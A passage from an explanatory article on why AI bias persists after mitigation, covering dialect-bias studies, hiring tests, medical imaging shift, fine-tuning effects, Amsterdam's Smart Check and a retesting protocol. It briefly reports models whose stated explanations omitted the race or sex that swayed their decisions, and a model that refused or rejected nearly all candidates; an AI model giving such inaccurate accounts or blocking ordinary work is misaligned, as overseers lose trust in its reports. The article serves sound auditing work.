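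| Proxies carry group information | A gap penalty or adversarial removal | Useful information goes too when base rates differ |
| The network relies on a shortcut | Retraining the last layer on balanced data | The network must also have learned the right features |
| A language model favours a group in decisions | Editing the direction for that trait | It needs access to the model's internal numbers |
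| Generated text repeats stereotypes | Preference training or counterfactual decoding | The model may ignore differences that matter |

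## Why bias remains after mitigation

A released system can still treat people as unequally as before, even if one of these methods reduced the measured disparity. The bias may remain in a form the test doesn't detect, or the fix may work only under test conditions. Even a real improvement can disappear when the system is used on different data or trained further. In live use, the disparity may also move to another group.

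### Bias that the test no longer detects

An early example comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that many language programs used to represent words before today's models. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. "Nurse" was closer to "she" than to "he", so researchers developed methods to make such words equally close to both. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each sex before treatment and used a program to sort their treated vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original lean 92.5% of the time for one well-known method and 85.6% for another, where guessing would give 50%. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

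Word vectors are now mainly of historical interest, but chatbots can have a similar problem. Their bias is overt when it appears in response to a prompt that names a group, and covert when the prompt only signals the group, for example through dialect. Training a model to speak respectfully about a named group may leave its covert bias unchanged.

### Dialect prejudice

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested for covert bias with pairs of texts. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and translations into Standard American English (SAE). One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up". The test has three steps:

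1. Put the AAE text into a prompt such as "A person who says [text] tends to be".
2. Record the probability that the model gives to each adjective on a list, such as "intelligent" or "lazy".
3. Repeat with the SAE translation and compare the probabilities.

The prompt never mentions race, and both texts have the same meaning, so any difference comes from the dialect. For each adjective, the score is

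q(lazy) = average over all pairs of log [P(lazy | AAE text) / P(lazy | SAE text)]

A positive score means the model associates the word more with AAE. If "lazy" had a probability of 2% after every AAE text and 1% after every translation, the score would be log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers also ran the test on unrelated tweets in each dialect, which is less controlled but closer to how people write, and got similar results.

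One study tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When a prompt named African Americans, the adjectives GPT-4 associated with them most strongly were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English (AAE), they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models also matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of AAE speakers and 62.1% of Standardized American English (SAE) speakers. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of AAE speakers and 22.8% of SAE speakers. No court decides cases this way, so the figures are better evidence of an association than of what would happen in a real trial.

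Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, whose training included human feedback on its answers. They rated how favourable each model's top adjectives were, from −2 to 2:

| | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overt: African Americans named | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert: AAE text only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt associations became much more positive, while the small change in the covert ones could be due to chance. The gap between them more than doubled, from 0.9 to 2.1 points, so a developer who tested only with named groups would have seen only the improvement. However, this comparison covers only one pair of models, and they differ in more than human feedback. Larger models similarly showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice than smaller ones.

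Hofmann and colleagues concluded from their tests that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain their results. They also found that single features of African American English (AAE), such as the use of "be" for habitual actions, were enough to trigger the models' stereotypes.

### What later dialect tests found

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of preference training. They applied three preference-training methods to Llama 3, a small open model, and measured its associations before and after. The overt associations changed more easily than the covert ones, whose overall pattern stayed much the same. This result held with longer training, other preference datasets and a different starting model, Mistral. It also held when the researchers translated about 75,000 training examples into AAE, although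 this shifted the associations somewhat.

These results support Hofmann and colleagues' conclusion that covert bias is hard to remove, but the bias took a different form. Llama 3 associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with AAE, and neutral ones with SAE. Its overt associations with African Americans were also unfavourable, so its overt answers did not mask a covert prejudice. Barnhart and colleagues had the resources to adjust only a small set of added weights, and fuller training might achieve more. Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had trained much more heavily, showed less difference between favourable and unfavourable traits, but it associated most traits of both kinds with SAE.

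Measured bias also depends on whether a model sees the texts separately or together. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. They measured the gap by Cohen's d, which is the average difference between the two scores in a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. When the models rated each tweet separately, they rated the SAE versions as more articulate, with a d of 0.59 to 0.69. When they saw both versions together, the gaps grew for most traits, and DeepSeek-V3's average d rose by 52%. An employer that has a model rank applicants against each other is also using side-by-side comparison, which produced the larger gaps.

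Telling the models which dialect they were reading did not reliably help, and in side-by-side comparisons it widened the gaps for two of the three. Hofmann and colleagues found overt bias to be milder, but their prompts named African Americans, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named only the dialect. Developers have probably trained models much more on prompts that name the group, which would explain the apparent conflict.

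They also tried to reduce the bias by training Llama 3.1 to give the AAE tweet the same score it had given the SAE version. When the model rated the tweets separately, d fell for about half of the traits and rose for others, including intelligence. The improvements did not consistently carry over to side-by-side comparisons. The paper's lists of improved traits are inconsistent, so the result for any one trait is uncertain.

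In a study described in Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada wrote 260 sets of sentences in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Comparing these varieties helps separate race from prestige, because models that reacted only to race should treat the two Nigerian varieties alike, while models that reacted only to prestige should favour the standard one. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, rated the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate. From over half a million scores, the researchers found that models can attach different stereotypes to different dialects. Abdullah told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that ordinary tests of a model's answers will not catch this bias because it lies in the probabilities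 the model gives to words.

Biased probabilities sometimes affect a model's answers. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, gave three models 15 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence in African American English (AAE) and one in Standard American English (SAE), and examined what the models wrote. Asked whether the writer was a software engineer or a janitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose janitor for 14 of the AAE sentences and 8 of the SAE ones. Llama 3.2 chose janitor for 3 AAE sentences and 1 SAE sentence, and Phi-4 Mini showed no difference.

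The researchers then tried three remedies. Another language model rated how biased each answer was, from 1 to 10, and the table shows how much higher the average was for AAE:

| Prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 2.03 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Ignore dialect and stereotypes | 0.67 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Reason step by step about bias | 0.68 | 1.95 | 0.30 |
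| Draft, critique, then revise | 0.38 | 0.51 | −0.04 |

The same instruction reduced the gap in one model and increased it in another, so a developer can't assume that a prompt will still work after switching models. Having the model criticise and revise its draft worked best for all three models. But the test used only 15 pairs, and some barely differ, such as "I'm just trying to get by" and "I'm just tryna get by". Part of Claude's improvement under step-by-step reasoning came from refusing to answer.

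Dialect and accent can also affect how well a model serves its users. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) found that Amazon's assistant Rufus gave worse answers to questions in minority dialects of English, especially when the questions contained typos. Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* that six models favored continuations in Standard American English even when a text had begun in African American English. Schlosser (2026), in *Accent bias*, reports a University of Washington study in which models from Google and OpenAI scored American and British speakers above Chinese and Nigerian speakers who read the same script.

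### Implicit associations

Psychologists measure associations that people may not admit to with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly someone pairs words such as "woman" and "career". Xuechunzi Bai, Angelina Wang and colleagues adapted it for chatbots in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (2025). Response times mean little for a chatbot, so they had models assign each word on a list to one of two names, such as Ben or Julia. The score is

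bias = (share of Ben's words that are about work) + (share of Julia's words that are about home) − 1

The score is 1 if the model always follows the stereotype, 0 if it leans neither way, and −1 if it always reverses the stereotype. If a model gives Ben seven work words and one home word, and gives Julia one work word and seven home words, the score is 7/8 + 7/8 − 1, or 0.75.

Bai, Wang and colleagues found widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health in eight models whose developers had trained them to avoid bias. The same models looked unbiased on standard benchmarks. One of the researchers' tests asked the models to make a decision, such as which of two people should lead a workshop on management and which should lead one on the home.

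The strongest objection to these tests is that they can exaggerate a slight preference, because the model must choose and cannot answer that the names are irrelevant. Psychologists also dispute how well the human version predicts behaviour. The chatbots' word associations did help predict their decisions in the second test, but those decisions were also forced choices.

To find hidden bias, a retest has to change how the prompt signals the group. If the original test named the groups, the retest can use dialects, voices or colleges instead. It should also compare people side by side if the system will rank them. If the developer has access to probabilities, they can reveal more than the answers alone. Kondapally and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 could give two tweets the same score for intelligence but with different confidence.

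### Fixes that fit only the test

Even an honest developer can overfit a bias fix to the test by trying many versions and keeping the best. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true gap of 5 percentage points, and the test measures each gap with a standard error of 3 points. The lowest of the 20 measurements will average about −0.6 points, so the chosen version will seem to have almost no gap. On new data, its measured gap will be about 5 points.

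Whether a fix works can also depend on details of the test prompt. In hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, written instructions not to discriminate stopped working when the researchers made the prompts realistic by adding a real company's name, location and description of its culture. They tried four instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White candidates with the same résumés. In Mistral Small, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

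Small changes to the task had large effects. The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding. It came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gap, but removing it made little difference.

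The models' explanations would not have exposed the problem. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, yet none of its explanations mentioned either. Editing the models' internal numbers remained more effective than instructing them, probably because an edit removes information that an instruction only asks the model to ignore. Even so, traces of a trait can remain after an edit removes its main direction, as Gonen and Goldberg warned.

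A later study, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), found a similar result for gender when it tested five models on hiring for Japanese companies. All five favoured women, even when explicitly told to disregard names and gender. The models inferred gender mainly from the name, so removing names before screening will probably reduce the bias more than asking the model to ignore them.

The measure of bias can also be misleading. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (Islam, 2026) studied messages about climate change that language models had written for men and for women. An index of persuasive language scored each message for agency, certainty and commands. Automatic word changes cut the average gap between messages for men and for women from 0.727 to 0.309. Yet two language models that had played no part in the editing rated the messages as further apart in style than before,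 by 0.05 and 0.06 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This may be because the messages for women used warmer language, which the index does not measure.

Islam also tested rewrites that a language model accepted only if it rated them as more equal, so its own ratings had to improve. An independent model confirmed the improvement on three of four measures. The effects were only 0.01 to 0.03 points, and Islam does not claim that a reader would notice them. The two independent models also often disagreed about individual messages, though they mostly agreed on which method was better. At least one accepted rewrite changed the age group the message addressed, so an editor should check the content as well as the score.

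A retest for this problem uses new people, realistic prompts and a judge that wasn't used to choose the fix. Human judges should also rate some of the outputs, because two language models can miss the same biases.

### Fairness that does not travel

A model can treat two groups equally at one hospital only because of the mix of patients there. Suppose a developer adjusts an X-ray model until it finds 82% of disease in both men and women at a hospital where half of the sick patients have advanced disease. It finds 98% of advanced cases and 66% of early cases in men, and 86% and 78% in women. At other hospitals, the same model produces different totals:

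| Share of sick patients with advanced disease | Disease found in men | Disease found in women |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (original hospital) | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| 20% | 72.4% | 79.6% |
| 80% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

The same model, used at three hospitals, favours women at one and men at another. Differences in scanners or record-keeping can also change which group a model favours. These are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it is used on.

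In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (2024), Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues trained thousands of networks on chest X-rays and others on images of skin and eyes, and tested several methods of reducing reliance on demographic shortcuts. The methods closed gaps between demographic groups on data like the training data while keeping accuracy high. But when the researchers tested the X-ray networks on images from other hospitals, the networks that had been fairest on the original data were often no longer the fairest.

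Yang, Zhang and colleagues looked for a better way to choose a network before using it at another hospital. The networks whose internal representations contained the least information about patients' age, race or sex tended to be fairer on new data than those with the smallest fairness gap on the original data. Developers can measure this information without access to the other hospital, but because the pattern is only a tendency, the measurement can't replace a test on that hospital's patients.

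A hospital can do this retest before using the model for care by running the model on its own past X-rays and calculating each group's error rates. If the model uses separate thresholds for men and women, the hospital should expect to reset them. It should also compare patients with equally severe disease, which would have revealed the differences in the example even at the original hospital.

### Fixes that later training undoes

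Companies often take a general model that someone else has made less biased and fine-tune it on their own data. If those data link a group with an outcome, fine-tuning can teach the model that link again, and the earlier fix does not penalise it.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Ryan Steed, Swetasudha Panda and colleagues reduced stereotypes in a language model, then fine-tuned it for two tasks: identifying people's occupations from short biographies and detecting toxic comments. Reducing the stereotypes beforehand did little to narrow the disparities in the finished classifiers, which depended more on the fine-tuning data. The original training still mattered, though, because simple changes to how often groups and labels appeared together in that data did not remove the disparities either.

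Xisen Jin, Francesco Barbieri and colleagues reported more encouraging results in an earlier study, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2021). They applied a bias remedy while fine-tuning a model on one task, then fine-tuned it again on another. The resulting model was less biased than one without the earlier remedy. They targeted bias in the model's decisions, while Steed, Panda and colleagues intervened before fine-tuning the model on any task, which may explain part of the difference. Both studies used older and much smaller models than today's chatbots.

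An early stage of training can also make a bias harder for later stages to change. In tests by Barnhart and colleagues, preference training shifted Llama 3's associations between traits and dialects by an average of 0.175 on the log scale, but by only 0.053 when ordinary fine-tuning on example answers came first. Chatbot developers usually do this fine-tuning before preference training.

To find this kind of failure, a company that buys a model needs to test it as supplied, then repeat the same test after fine-tuning, after adding its own instructions and after setting a threshold. If the gap appears between two of these tests, the company knows which step to examine. It can't locate the cause by testing only the finished product, and it learns little about that product by testing only the original model.

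### Smart Check in Amsterdam

*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes how the city tried to build a fair model for deciding which welfare applications officials should investigate, after the childcare benefits scandal. The model, Smart Check, was trained on past investigations. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and its designers avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. In tests, it still wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others.

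The city reweighted the training data, which greatly reduced that disparity in tests. But in a 2023 pilot on real applications, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others, so the bias had changed direction. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

Reweighting can reverse a bias because it corrects for a pattern in old records. Suppose past caseworkers investigated non-Dutch applicants too readily, and the weights lower those applicants' risk scores to compensate. If new applicants differ from the old ones, the same correction may be too large and leave Dutch applicants with the higher rate of false flags. Weights that balance the data by nationality also don't balance it by sex. The Amsterdam pilot was short, so some of the change there may have been chance.

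Smart Check also supports retesting. The city measured the model's errors again in live use, for groups other than the one it had tried to protect, and stopped before using it widely. A developer who had checked only whether migrants were still at a disadvantage would have concluded that the fix had worked.

### When a remaining gap is not a failure

Some gaps that remain after mitigation are noise, especially when a retest covers many groups, and others are too small to matter. Islam's effects were statistically detectable mainly because the study compared matched pairs, and they may be too small for anyone to notice.

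Other gaps reflect a legitimate use of context. A chatbot may respond to African American English in standard English because that is its usual style, and some users would find an imitation of their dialect patronising. A model may also reasonably guess from someone's writing that they are American. But describing them as lazy is unjustified, because a sentence with the same meaning in another dialect did not lead to that description.

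Some improvements have lasted, such as the one in Microsoft's face-analysis program. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models on paired résumés, using over 24,000 pairs of applications for each model. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured White candidates by 2.1 percentage points, its 2024 model favoured Black candidates by 0.6 points, and its 2026 model showed no racial gap. That is progress on this test, but Karvonen and Marks found that gaps can return when a prompt becomes more realistic.

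### Which findings apply to newer models

Many of the best-known results come from models that few people still use. Researchers have repeated some of them on newer models, with mixed results:

| Older finding | Later test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models up to GPT-4 have covert dialect bias | Kondapally and colleagues and Ullasci and colleagues, on models including DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Repeated, but the size varies greatly by model |
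| Human feedback leaves covert bias in place | Barnhart and colleagues, on Llama 3 and Mistral | Mostly repeated, with a different pattern of stereotypes |
| Fairness instructions fail in hiring | *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, on five models in a Japanese setting | Repeated for sex |
| GPT-3.5 favours White and male names | *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, on models up to 2026 | Reversed or gone |

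The dialect studies mostly used small or open-weight models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest commercial ones. The evidence on distribution shift comes mainly from image classifiers, and the evidence on fine-tuning from small language models. These mechanisms could affect any trained system, but the size of the effect in a current chatbot has to be measured.

### How to retest a system

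A retest should be able to show that the fix failed. It needs the original system, the changed system and people who played no part in developing either.

1. Write down the disparity that the fix should reduce, the metric and the largest gap that would be acceptable. Do this before seeing any results, and list the differences that the task justifies.
2. Run both systems on the same new cases. Report each group's error rates as well as the gap, so that levelling down is visible. Include groups that the fix did not target, and combinations of groups.
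3. Change the signal. Replace a stated group with a name, dialect, voice or college, and compare people side by side if the system will rank them.
4. Use the real prompt, documents and selection rate. Vary the details that might change in use, such as the employer or the number of vacancies.
5. Measure the outcome in a second way. Use a judge that did not help to choose the fix, and have people check a sample without knowing which system produced it.
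6. Test at each site, and repeat the test after fine-tuning, a change of model or a new threshold.
7. Run a pilot in which the system makes recommendations but does not affect decisions. Check a random sample of the cases it does not select, since its missed cases are otherwise invisible.
8. Set a date for the next test and a gap that would stop the system before then.

The sample must be large enough to show that the gap is small. If both groups' true positive rates are near 80%, detecting a 5-point gap four times out of five takes about 1,000 people in each group who actually have the outcome. With that sample, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 points. A measured gap of 1 point then has an interval from −2.5 to 4.5, which supports the claim that the true gap is under 5 points. With only 100 such people per group, the interval would run from about −10 to 12, and the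 same 1-point gap would not show that the fix had worked.
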